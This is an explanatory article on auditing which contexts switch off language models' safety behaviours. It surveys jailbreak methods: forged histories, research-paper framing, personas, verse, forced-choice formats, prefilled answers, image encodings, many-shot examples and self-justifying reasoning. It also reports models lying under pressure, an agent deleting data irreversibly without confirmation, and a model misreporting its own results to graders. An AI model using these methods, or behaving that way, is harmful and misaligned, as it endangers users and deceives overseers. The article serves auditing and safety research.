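# How auditors search for contexts that switch off a language model's safety behaviours

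## Safety behaviours, the contexts that remove them, and the search problem

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, work by continuing the text they receive. Their developers train them to hold back in some situations, for example by declining a harmful request, admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer, or checking with the user before deleting files. Whether a model does so depends on its context, meaning everything it reads before it answers. Besides the request, that includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation, attached documents and the output of any tools.

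Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, tested one request in several contexts. Someone on a security forum had asked whether a password-guessing program could get past a limit on login attempts by appearing to come from many internet addresses at once. They said the website was their own. The language model MiniMax M2.5 refused to help when given the question alone. It helped when the researchers put the same question, word for word, at the end of a conversation containing two forged replies in which the assistant agreed to help with it.

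Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 ambiguous security requests on eight models. The models complied in 75.3% of cases when the request came alone, in 81.0% after a forged history of acceptance and in 57.8% after a forged history of refusal. Context therefore shifted behaviour in both directions, but the forged refusals had the larger effect. Auditors, who test models for dangerous failures, worry mostly about contexts that make models laxer, and they want to find these before users come across them by accident or attackers search for them.

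### Refusal, honesty and caution as things to count

An auditor first needs a behaviour that can be counted. For refusal, Yang and colleagues sort responses into four outcomes. The model may decline, give bounded help that leaves out the operational part, or comply in full. The fourth is a provider block, where a filter around the model returns nothing that the model wrote. With the login question, bounded help would mean advice on testing the site without evading the limit. A simple count of refusals would miss that answer and would also count provider blocks as the model's own refusals.

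Honesty is harder to test, because a false answer may be a lie or a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking about the same fact under different conditions. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example in a press statement. The others ask neutrally, three times, to establish which answer the model gives consistently. If the statement under pressure contradicts that answer, it counts as a lie, whether or not the consistent answer was correct. Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The pressure prompt is a context that may remove honesty, and the neutral questions serve as its control. Models with no consistent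 answer go into a separate category, so MASK does not measure whether a model admits that it does not know.

Caution matters most for agents, which act through tools instead of only writing. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives a model an instruction, a short description of the situation and one proposed action, and checks whether the model acts, asks for approval, requests a missing fact or refuses. Its core is 48 pairs of scenarios, matched except for whether the user really asked for the action, whether anyone can undo it or whether other people will see the result. For example, one pair contrasts moving a file to the trash with deleting it permanently. People disagree a good deal about the right answer. Three annotators had an agreement score of 0.543 on whether the model should simply act, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

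### When a context counts as disabling

Let x be a request, c a context and B a safety behaviour. An auditor runs the model many times on x alone and records the share of runs that show B, written P(B | x). The auditor then adds c, leaves x as it was, and records the new share, P(B | c, x). The context is *disabling* for B on that request when

P(B | x) − P(B | c, x) ≥ δ,

where δ is a margin that the auditor fixes in advance. The definition uses rates because models choose their words partly at random, and the same input can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next. "Alone" is a convenience too. In practice it means the plainest setting available, often with a short system prompt.

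Giving a model tools can greatly reduce how often it refuses harmful tasks. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful tasks in ordinary conversation and in a setting with tools. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 94.1% of them in conversation. A system prompt that encouraged it to behave as an agent made almost no difference (96.3%). When the researchers added descriptions of the tools needed for the task but still asked for an answer in words, refusal fell to 55.1% or 39.5%, depending on the system prompt. An instruction to carry out the task lowered refusal to 9.6%. Refusal fell in all eight models, by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points.

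A drop of this kind may be appropriate. *CASE-Bench* (2025), a test set that pairs queries with described circumstances, is based on the observation that some circumstances make a query safe, and that refusing it in those circumstances is also an error. For example, a question about lethal doses may be safe to answer on a hospital's internal system. The formula doesn't account for this, so a person has to judge whether the context should have changed the answer.

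A drop in refusals does not always mean that a safeguard in particular has failed. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of random text. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, though the results section describes a fall of only half. But by then Grok's performance on harmless tasks had fallen to zero, so it may have refused less simply because it had stopped following the task.

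Auditors are most troubled by silent failures, in which nothing in the output shows that a safeguard is missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a run in which an instruction escalated from archiving a limited set of items to a sweeping deletion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried out the irreversible deletion without giving a warning or asking for confirmation, then reported success. In another run, an agent tried to transfer $5 million and was stopped only by a lack of funds, so checking the balance afterwards would not have revealed the attempt. An auditor can detect a silent failure only by comparing the run with another in which the model did stop and ask.

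### The parts of a model

Explaining why a behaviour has gone missing requires looking inside the model. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the vector at each position. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total from the first layer to the last is called the *residual stream*.

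Many concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Researchers find such a direction by averaging the residual stream over prompts that have some property and subtracting the average over prompts that lack it. The best-known example is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found in a range of open chat models (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

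Averaging over many prompts is imprecise, and the individual numbers in a vector are hard to interpret because each contributes to many unrelated concepts. To get around this, researchers train a separate network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. These entries are called *features*, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. A *transcoder* is similar, but it uses a few features to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input.

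Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, write this down compactly. A transcoder feature has an encoder vector e, which detects a pattern in the residual stream r, and a decoder vector d, which the feature adds to the output when it is active. Its activation is

a = σ(e · r),

where σ turns anything below a threshold into zero. On a typical prompt about 99% of features sit at zero. Features also affect one another, since what one adds to the residual stream another reads later on. The strength of that effect is the product of the earlier feature's decoder and the later feature's encoder, and researchers call it an *attribution edge*. A positive edge raises the later feature. A negative edge lowers it.

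An *inhibitor* is a component that, when active, reduces the activity of another component that a safety behaviour depends on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for dangerous chemicals becomes active above 1, and that a request by itself drives it to 3. The context activates a feature for fiction at strength 5, which has an edge of −0.5 to the chemicals feature. The total is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the chemicals feature stays at zero. Swain and Dutta point out that a feature can therefore be inactive either because nothing in the input activates it or because other features are suppressing it. A tool that lists only active features omits it in both cases.

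What an auditor can see depends on their access to the model. With *black-box* access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, like any customer of a commercial service. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations, change them, and observe the effects.

### Three reasons for a missing behaviour

When a model fails to refuse or to stop, it may not have recognised the risk, it may have recognised the risk while something inside it inhibited the safety behaviour, or it may have weighed the risk and gone ahead. "Recognised" here means only that the model's activations, or its answer to a direct question, distinguish the harmful case from the harmless one.

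A model's recognition of harm and its refusal can occur separately, as Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They took harmless instructions and appended a question about whether the instruction could cause harm, worded so that a model would have to answer "Certainly" if it judged the instruction harmful. Pushing the model's activations along a harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model refuse an ordinary request.

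Jailbreaks, inputs written to make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse, exploit this gap in different ways. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three successful attacks. An attack that gives the model a persona left the harm signal in place and lowered the refusal signal. An attack that disguises the request as code lowered both. An attack that rewords the request lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal, and the model still complied, so the two signals cannot fully explain compliance. Recognition of harm could also come late, with the harm signal returning strongly under the persona and rewording attacks while the model was already writing the harmful answer.

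The results of Rodríguez and colleagues' tool experiment look more like inhibition. Information about harm remained easy to read from the activations whether or not tools were present, but models with tools needed a much stronger harm signal before they refused. This only suggests inhibition, because a weak link between the harm signal and refusal would produce the same result without an inhibitor. Swain and Dutta provide more direct evidence. They found particular safety features that other features suppress more strongly when a jailbreak succeeds.

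The evidence for the third reason comes from models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open models that had been trained further on harmless mathematics and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of harmful requests. Afterwards, they did so for 60% to 95%. In a sizeable share of these failures, the model's reasoning included a justification for complying, such as assuming that someone who asked how to steal card details must be a security professional. In more than 85% of such cases, the reasoning had first identified the request as harmful. The model's own reasoning had become part of the context that switched off its refusals. However, in the model that Yong and Bach examined most closely, the internal harm signal weakened as the justifications accumulated, and strengthening the signal brought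 refusals back, so these failures are not purely cases of a model recognising harm and choosing to comply.

Outward behaviour seldom shows which reason applies. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When asked whether to proceed, agents that reasoned before answering said "stop" on 90–97% of harmful tasks. When acting, the same agents carried out 18–51% of the harms, most of which they had said "stop" to when asked. Perhaps the agents didn't recognise the risk while acting, or perhaps they did and it had no effect on their actions. Better recognition is needed in the first case but would do little in the second, where something else suppresses the response.

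### Easy to confirm, hard to find

*Eliciting bad contexts* (Irving et al., 2025) describes the search problem. Suppose a model behaves well in context A, but would lie or insert a security hole into code in some related context B. The auditor is given A and has to find B. The problem is frustrating because it is so concrete. The auditor is looking for a piece of text, and can check any candidate by running the model on it and looking at the output. A method that worked would have uses beyond ordinary testing. For example, if one model monitors another for attacks, the auditor could search for an input that makes the monitor let an attack through.

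The trouble is the number of candidates. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a realistic size. There are then 10^500 possible contexts of just 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, and Grok 4 Fast accepts two million tokens. Confirming a large effect, by contrast, takes a few dozen runs with the context and a few dozen without. (This assumes that someone can recognise the failure in the output. That is fairly easy for refusal and less so for caution, as the disagreement among the DelegationBench annotators suggests.)

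Irving and colleagues also assume that the model in some sense knows about context B and would reveal it if it were honest. One commenter doubted this, because a model probably stores no list of the situations in which it would misbehave and may have to reason its way to a decision in each one. If so, the auditor would have no list to extract and would have to construct believable situations and see what the model does in them.

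Another commenter's more basic objection was that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model say almost anything. By the commenter's figures, controlling the vector at a single input position is enough to dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. Searching over real tokens is less powerful, but it also works. If a model is safe only when no bad context exists for it, then no model is safe, and an auditor learns nothing new by finding a bad context.

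Irving accepted that this was a real problem, but replied that one can still ask whether a model is likely to go wrong "under nonadversarial distributions of inputs", meaning the kinds of text it would receive if nobody were trying to break it. Another commenter suggested restricting the search to plausible inputs, as judged by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. That would exclude the gibberish that unrestricted optimisation tends to produce.

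The restriction seems right, but perplexity is a rough stand-in for it. The conversation that changed MiniMax's answer was fluent even though it was forged. A page of server error messages may look like noise but be what an agent reads in ordinary use. The auditor wants contexts that could arise in use, and identifying them takes some knowledge of how people use the model. Irving and colleagues expected the search to need white-box access, even though black-box access is enough to confirm a result. They wrote that none of the methods they had in mind worked yet.

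## Kinds of context known to remove refusals

An auditor looking for disabling contexts can start from the ones that researchers have already documented. For refusal, these fall into rough groups according to what they change. Some suggest who is asking and why. Others give the model a character to play, restrict the form of its answer or fill its context with examples. A last group consists of text that the model writes itself, when it reasons before answering. (Other behaviours have contexts of their own. Politically sensitive words can worsen the code a model writes, a few system-prompt lines changed how xAI's Grok behaved, telling an agent that it is in a simulation may make it less careful, and a familiar name can stop a model from saying "I don't know".)

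Most of the evidence comes from jailbreak research, where the effect of context is often hard to isolate. People who build jailbreaks want something that works, so they often reword the request as well as add context, and many never try the plain request for comparison.

### Field of work

A model has only context to distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner who may ask the same question. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, tested whether signs of a professional field make models more compliant. They placed each of eight harmful requests, on subjects from chemical weapons to lottery fraud, after the abstract of a research paper and a short discussion of it. Another model scored the responses of Llama-4-Scout, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 3 Pro from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

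A paper mostly loosened refusals on its own subject. With a virology abstract in the context, the request about making a virus scored between 0.78 and 0.96. The chemistry request, paired with a chemistry abstract, scored 0.92 in Llama and 0.76 in Claude but only 0.38 in Gemini. One exception was a pairing of bomb-making with organ trafficking, which scored 0.99 in Llama. An abstract about jailbreak research, however, loosened refusals on almost every subject. In Gemini it averaged 0.88 over the eight requests, compared with 0.51 for papers that matched the requests' subjects. Hung and colleagues think this is because safety papers routinely discuss every kind of threat, so models have learned to connect such papers with all of them.

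The study has no scores for the same requests without an abstract, so it shows which contexts loosen refusals more than others, but not how much each one loosens them. The abstract alone may not be enough to remove a refusal. In one example, Qwen3-8B still refused a harmful request that came straight after the academic discussion, and complied only when the request was reworked to sound like part of that discussion.

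Hung and colleagues also built an automated attack that uses this effect, which succeeded on 93% to 100% of 100 requests across seven leading models. When each attempt used one wording instead of eight, success on GPT-5.2 fell from 93% to 54%. On a sample of 20 answers from GPT-5, automated grading gave a success rate of 85% to 95%, compared with 65% from human graders.

Still, this context is very likely to occur in ordinary use, because chemists and safety researchers often paste abstracts into chatbots. Some loosening of refusals may be right, but anyone can paste an abstract, so it doesn't show that the user is a researcher.

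### Persona and fiction

*PersonaHate* (2026) tested ways to generate hateful text for research on hate speech. It compared direct requests to three models with requests to write as a particular persona, using 3,400 prompts of each kind. With a persona, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell from 96.2% to 29.5%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 100% to 79.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 100% to 87.7%. The count relied on stock phrases such as "I cannot", so it would have missed refusals worded differently.

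A persona can also strengthen refusals. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%. Many personas may have very little effect. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability, and counted needless refusals on harmless tasks such as judging politeness. Personas had less effect on more capable models.

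Literary form can have a large effect on whether a harmful request succeeds, even when the meaning stays the same. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) compares 1,197 harmful requests in prose with 1,200 versions in verse. The prose requests succeeded 10.44% of the time and the verse versions 46.92%.

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in 40 short stories and asked 26 models to analyse the stories. On average, 71.3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from about a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3 Max. The study did not compare these results with those for the plain requests, and the analysis task may have mattered as much as the story. When models refused, they rarely identified the harmful content, so they may have been reacting to the odd format.

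Role-play and storytelling are common uses of chatbots. A story with a complete harmful procedure inside it is much less so.

### The form of the answer

Some models that refuse harmful open questions comply more often when the format leaves no obvious place to refuse. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Choices Become Risks*, put 300 harmful questions to 14 models, first as open questions and then as multiple-choice questions in which every option was harmful. On the Chinese version, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 1.0% on the open questions to 31.0% when it had to choose an option and explain, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0% to 72.3%. GPT-5 reached only 1.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 5.7%.

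Choosing an option is not very harmful in itself, so Chen and colleagues also measured the share of answers that contained concrete steps or other practical help. Averaged over all the models, this share rose from 4.7% to 53.4%.

Adding a fifth option, to refuse, cut DeepSeek's compliance on the English questions from 96.7% to 6.7%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 70.0% to 64.7%. In another check, the researchers kept the harmful question but made all the options harmless. The rate of seriously harmful answers, which had ranged from 26.7% to 71.0% across four models, fell to 2.0% or less. The harmful options must therefore have contributed to the failure, because having to choose was not enough to cause it.

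Software often makes a model pick from a fixed list, for instance in content moderation or form filling, and a developer can easily forget to include an option to decline. A list with only harmful options would be unusual.

Another restriction on form is an answer that someone else has already begun. Given a request x, a model normally draws the first token of its answer from P(y₁ | x), and safety training makes the opening of a refusal likely at that point. If someone else supplies the first k tokens, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model never makes that choice. It continues from

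P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ),

where a refusal is much less likely.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 models that anyone can download, using 179 plainly harmful requests and allowing five attempts per request. Among six recent large models, the best kind of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four models, 74% for GLM-4.7, and a smaller share for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Part of this weakness was present without an opening, since DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests when asked each one 115 times with no opening.

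Openings that only agreed to help succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, far less often than more elaborate ones. Against GPT-OSS-120B, all 23 kinds of opening together succeeded on 25% of requests when the model could reason first and on at least 99% when it could not. Several other models wrote harmful instructions in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, so an auditor who read only the answer would record a refusal.

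Several providers let developers write the start of the model's answer, which is useful for controlling its format. Starting with the opening words of a harmful answer can remove refusals, but few developers would do this.

With models that accept images, a picture can also stand in for a word. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) compared pictures with written versions of the same trick on six models, counting a success if any of five attempts worked. When a harmless object replaced a harmful one, pictures worked more often on three models and text on the other three. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with 45.6% of the picture versions and 19.0% of the written ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 4.1% and 8.1%. But when the researchers encoded whole requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40.9% of those in visual symbols and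 10.7% of those in invented words. Users often send chatbots pictures, but rarely pictures of these kinds.

### Many examples

Models copy patterns in their context, including patterns of bad behaviour. In 2024, Anil and colleagues at Anthropic described an extreme case called many-shot jailbreaking. The context contains up to hundreds of examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, and the model complies more often as the number of examples grows.

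The forged history of acceptance in Yang and colleagues' experiment was a very short version of this. When Hadeliya and colleagues added random padding, which made the context longer without adding examples, it had no consistent effect on refusals. Nobody would assemble hundreds of harmful examples by accident, but a long session in which a model keeps agreeing to doubtful requests might produce a similar context.

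### The model's own reasoning

In Yong and Bach's study of self-jailbreaking, models talked themselves into complying after they had identified a request as harmful. Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, provide a way to see how common this is. They collected 1,018 pieces of written reasoning from four open models, all at least partly harmful, and labelled each of the 56,931 sentences by its role. (Claude Sonnet 4.6 did nearly all the labelling, following examples from human annotators.)

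The model recognised that it should refuse and then overrode this in 0.52% of all sentences. It credited the user with a good motive in 1.37% and recast the request as acceptable in 1.16%. Small percentages are expected because one such sentence can precede dozens of harmful ones. The sentences just before the first harmful content are more informative. In 70% of the cases that reached such content, the previous five sentences contained neither caution nor an excuse, and the model simply started on the task.

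This does not contradict Yong and Bach, who studied different models and looked at more than a few sentences before the harm, but it suggests that models often comply without first producing a justification. Because Kakkar and colleagues selected reasoning that had gone wrong, their data cannot show how much an excuse raises the risk. In one of their additional examples, Gemma 2 9B treated a request about trapping wild birds as educational but still refused.

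Models that reason before answering produce this kind of reasoning in ordinary use. It is awkward to test because the model writes it anew each time and an auditor can't simply add or remove it.

### How far the numbers compare

The studies measure different things, so the figures below do not rank the contexts by danger.

| Context | Study | Tested on | Without it | With it | In ordinary use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
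| Field of work | Hung and colleagues | 3 models, 8 requests | Not measured | Harm score 0.14–0.96 with a matching paper | Often |
| Persona | *PersonaHate* | 3 models, 3,400 prompts each way | 0–3.8% not refused | 12.3–70.5% not refused | Often, seldom for hateful text |
| Verse | *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* | 2,397 prompts | 10.44% | 46.92% | Seldom |
| Forced choice | Chen and colleagues | 14 models, 300 questions | 4.7% seriously harmful | 53.4% seriously harmful | Sometimes, seldom with only harmful options |
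| Answer already begun | Struppek and colleagues | 50 models, 179 requests | Up to 83% for DeepSeek-R1 in 115 tries | Over 90% for DeepSeek-R1 in 5 tries | Sometimes, seldom with a harmful opening |
| Picture for a word | Azulay and colleagues | 6 models | 8.1–58.8% (written version) | 4.1–52.0% | Hardly ever |
| Own reasoning | Kakkar and colleagues | 4 models, 1,018 pieces of reasoning | Not measured | All harmful, by selection | Always, in reasoning models |

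Broader tests give smaller effects. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, applied eleven known attacks to 264 prompts on eight open-weight systems. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, with role-play among the most effective attacks. However, three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, possibly because they recognised the signs of a jailbreak and refused, or because they failed to understand the altered prompts.

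### Two explanations from 2023

Researchers still explain many of these results with two ideas from *Jailbroken* (2023), in which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt asked why safety training had failed in GPT-4 and other leading models of the time. The first is *competing objectives*. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual form, such as encoded text, without having learned to refuse it in that form.

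Starting the model's answer for it is the strongest case for competing objectives, because continuing the text conflicts with refusing. Forced choice looks similar, since the model mostly stops complying when a refusal option lets it follow the format and refuse at the same time. But in the test with harmless options, the model was still under pressure to choose, and the dangerous answers almost disappeared. It is also a little surprising that openings that merely agree to help have such a weak effect. Perhaps developers have since trained models to resist the obvious openings but not the less obvious ones, in which case mismatched generalisation would also be part of the explanation.

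Both ideas fit fiction and verse, so it is hard to tell which applies. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) treats storytelling as a competing objective, while a poem looks more like a form that safety training missed. Model size offers a partial test. If refusals fail because a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, larger models should be more vulnerable to unusual forms, because they understand more of them. Bisconti and colleagues report this pattern for the poems in their earlier study, but not for their stories. In Maple and colleagues' benchmark, the three smaller systems lost the most safety, although three is too few to draw a conclusion.

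When images remove refusals more effectively than text, the result is consistent with mismatched generalisation, because safety training on text may not carry over to images. It is also consistent with mismatched generalisation for text to be more effective, since the model may have failed to understand the image.

Personas fit the 2023 ideas less well. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) added a direction for a compliant persona to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, and refusals fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer hardly restored them. Removing the persona direction at layer 20 brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction at a nearby layer had no effect. The model seems to have formed a refusal signal that the persona then kept from reaching the output. This is consistent with both 2023 ideas,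 but neither gives a reason to expect it. However, the experiment changed activations rather than the prompt, and more than half of the altered outputs were incoherent or otherwise degraded. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), mainly a study of models built without attention, offers some support from role-play attacks. In one setting, 38.0% of the attacks still worked after refusal was strengthened, and 17.5% worked when the persona was also suppressed.

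The model's own reasoning is even harder to classify. An excuse for complying might reflect a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but most of the harmful reasoning that Kakkar and colleagues examined showed no such conflict just before the harm began.

Conflicting instructions and strange formats explain field of work least well of all these contexts. Safety training covers chemistry questions in plain prose, and a chemistry abstract gives no instruction that conflicts with refusing. The abstract seems to change the model's estimate of who is asking. Hung and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate technical fluency with legitimate purposes. If so, the model is misjudging the circumstances, and an auditor who searched only for conflicting instructions and strange formats would miss the failure.

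## Measuring whether a context has removed a behaviour

An auditor uses two rates to decide whether a context is disabling. If the auditor mislabels answers or collects too few, the rates can be wrong enough that the auditor flags a context that isn't disabling or misses one that is.

### Labelling the answers

The easiest method is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases, as *PersonaHate* does. This misses refusals that are worded differently, and it counts an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then helps. These errors distort the results most when the context changes how the model words its answers. For example, a model playing a character may refuse in that character's voice, and the search would then miss the refusal and make it look as though the persona had removed it. This error may account for part of the large effect of personas reported in *PersonaHate*.

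Another shortcut is to measure refusal before the model writes anything. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming first, and the auditor adds up the probabilities of the tokens that usually open a refusal. This takes a single pass through the model and yields a graded number instead of a yes or no, so it suits methods that compare many small changes. LOCA, a technique for locating where refusal is lost, uses a first-token measure. But the weak effect of merely agreeable openings in Struppek and colleagues' tests suggests that the opening may not determine the rest of the answer. If a model reasons before it answers, the auditor learns almost nothing from its first token.

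More often, auditors pass the whole answer to a second language model, called a judge, with instructions for scoring it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge trained for StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The judge scores each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the study counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. With a lower cut-off, the failure rates would have been the same or higher.

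Judges handle partial help and odd phrasing better than keywords do, but they also make mistakes. In Hung and colleagues' small check on GPT-5, for example, automated grading counted more successful attacks than human graders did. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested whether four models acting as research assistants would sabotage safety research. Their judge did worse on this subtler behaviour. It flagged a small share of runs, and human reviewers who read some of these found that every one they read was a false alarm, mostly because the model had reasonable grounds for a choice that was not the best one.

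That is roughly what to expect when a behaviour is rare. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports a failure rate of

s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose 0.1% of answers are real failures (p), and the judge flags 90% of those (s) and 1% of the acceptable answers (f). The reported failure rate is then about 1.1%, and about eleven in twelve flags are wrong. The auditor can't detect this from a single figure for agreement between the judge and humans, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree with them 99.9% of the time. The auditor needs to measure s and f separately, which means having people read some of the unflagged answers too.

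The judge's errors do little harm if their rates are the same with and without the context. The formula is equivalent to f + (s − f)·p, so the measured difference between the two conditions is the true difference multiplied by s − f. In the example, s − f is 0.89, so the effect looks slightly smaller than it is. But if the context changes s or f, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same.

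Human labels are the usual standard, but people disagree, as the DelegationBench annotators did, and can be misled. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming some runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that automated graders had marked as cheating. The model's account was so plausible that it seemed to peralice that the graders had a bug. Looking more closely, peralice found that Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code. The graders were right, and a person who read only the model's explanation would have overruled them.

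### False alarms among many contexts

An auditor who screens many contexts can usually afford only a few samples of each. Suppose a model complies with some harmful request 2% of the time whatever the context, and the auditor tries 1,000 contexts with 20 samples each. The probability of exactly k compliances in one context is

P(k) = C(20, k) · 0.02^k · 0.98^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of 20. This gives 66.8% for no compliances, 27.2% for one and 5.3% for two, which leaves 0.7% for three or more. About 7 of the 1,000 contexts will therefore show at least three compliances, although none of them has any effect.

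If the search also includes five contexts that raise compliance to 30%, nearly all of them will reach three compliances, but so will about seven contexts that leave compliance at 2%, so most of the hits will be false. Auditors can filter out the false hits by drawing fresh samples for the hits alone. With 50 new samples each, a context at 2% would produce six or more compliances about once in 2,000 tries, while a context at 30% would do so 99.9% of the time. The second round takes 600 samples, compared with 20,000 for the first.

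The auditor can't reuse the original 20 samples, because they chose these contexts for their high counts in those samples. Every false hit had a compliance rate of at least 15% in the first round, although its true rate was 2%. This selection also inflates the first-round estimates of real effects, so the auditor should report the rate from the second round.

Screening also misses some contexts that weaken the safety behaviour. A context that raises compliance from 2% to 10% produces three or more compliances in 20 samples only 32% of the time, so about two-thirds of such contexts are never retested. The auditor can lower the threshold to two, but this produces about 60 false hits instead of 7. Fresh samples also don't correct a biased judge. If a context full of quoted instructions leads the judge to flag harmless answers, it will do so again in the second round.

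It also helps to test several wordings of the request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to bypass any safeguard. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of a harmful answer from 0.0002 to 0.45, and Llama-3.1-8B's from about one in eight million to 0.28. These are the extremes of 25 attempts, but they show that if the request changes along with the context, as it does in much jailbreak research, the wording alone could account for the whole effect.

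### Failures too rare to sample

An audit that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on how often they occur. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so an auditor can exclude only rates above that with 95% confidence. After 300 samples without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million samples without a failure in each context. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

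Angell and colleagues measured how much a small sample can miss. They gave five small open models the StrongREJECT requests without a jailbreak. They first generated one answer per request by choosing the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers per request from the model's probabilities.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
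|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but differ by ten percentage points in the second. But the second column is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000, 63% of requests with only acceptable answers would appear to have a harmful one. Olmo's 17.9% implies that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

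A context can also make a rare failure far more likely without an auditor noticing. If it raises the rate from one in ten million to one in a thousand, an auditor who takes 300 samples has a 74% chance of seeing no failures. The refusal rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, which is less than any margin δ an auditor is likely to choose. The ratio of the two failure rates is more useful than the difference when failures are rare and serious, but an auditor can't calculate it if no failures appear in the samples with or without the context.

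### Estimating rare failures

The main contribution of Angell and colleagues is a way to estimate such rates with far fewer samples. They make an unsafe copy of the model that gives harmful answers often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the fact that the original would seldom have given those answers. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Write p(y | c, x) for the probability that the original model gives answer y to request x in context c, q(y | c, x) for the copy's probability of the same answer, and h(y) for the judge's label, 1 if harmful and 0 if not. With k answers from the copy, the estimated failure rate is

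(1/k) · Σ h(yᵢ) · p(yᵢ | c, x) / q(yᵢ | c, x).

For example, if the copy gives a harmful answer one time in a hundred and the original gives it one time in a million, that answer counts as 0.0001 of a failure.

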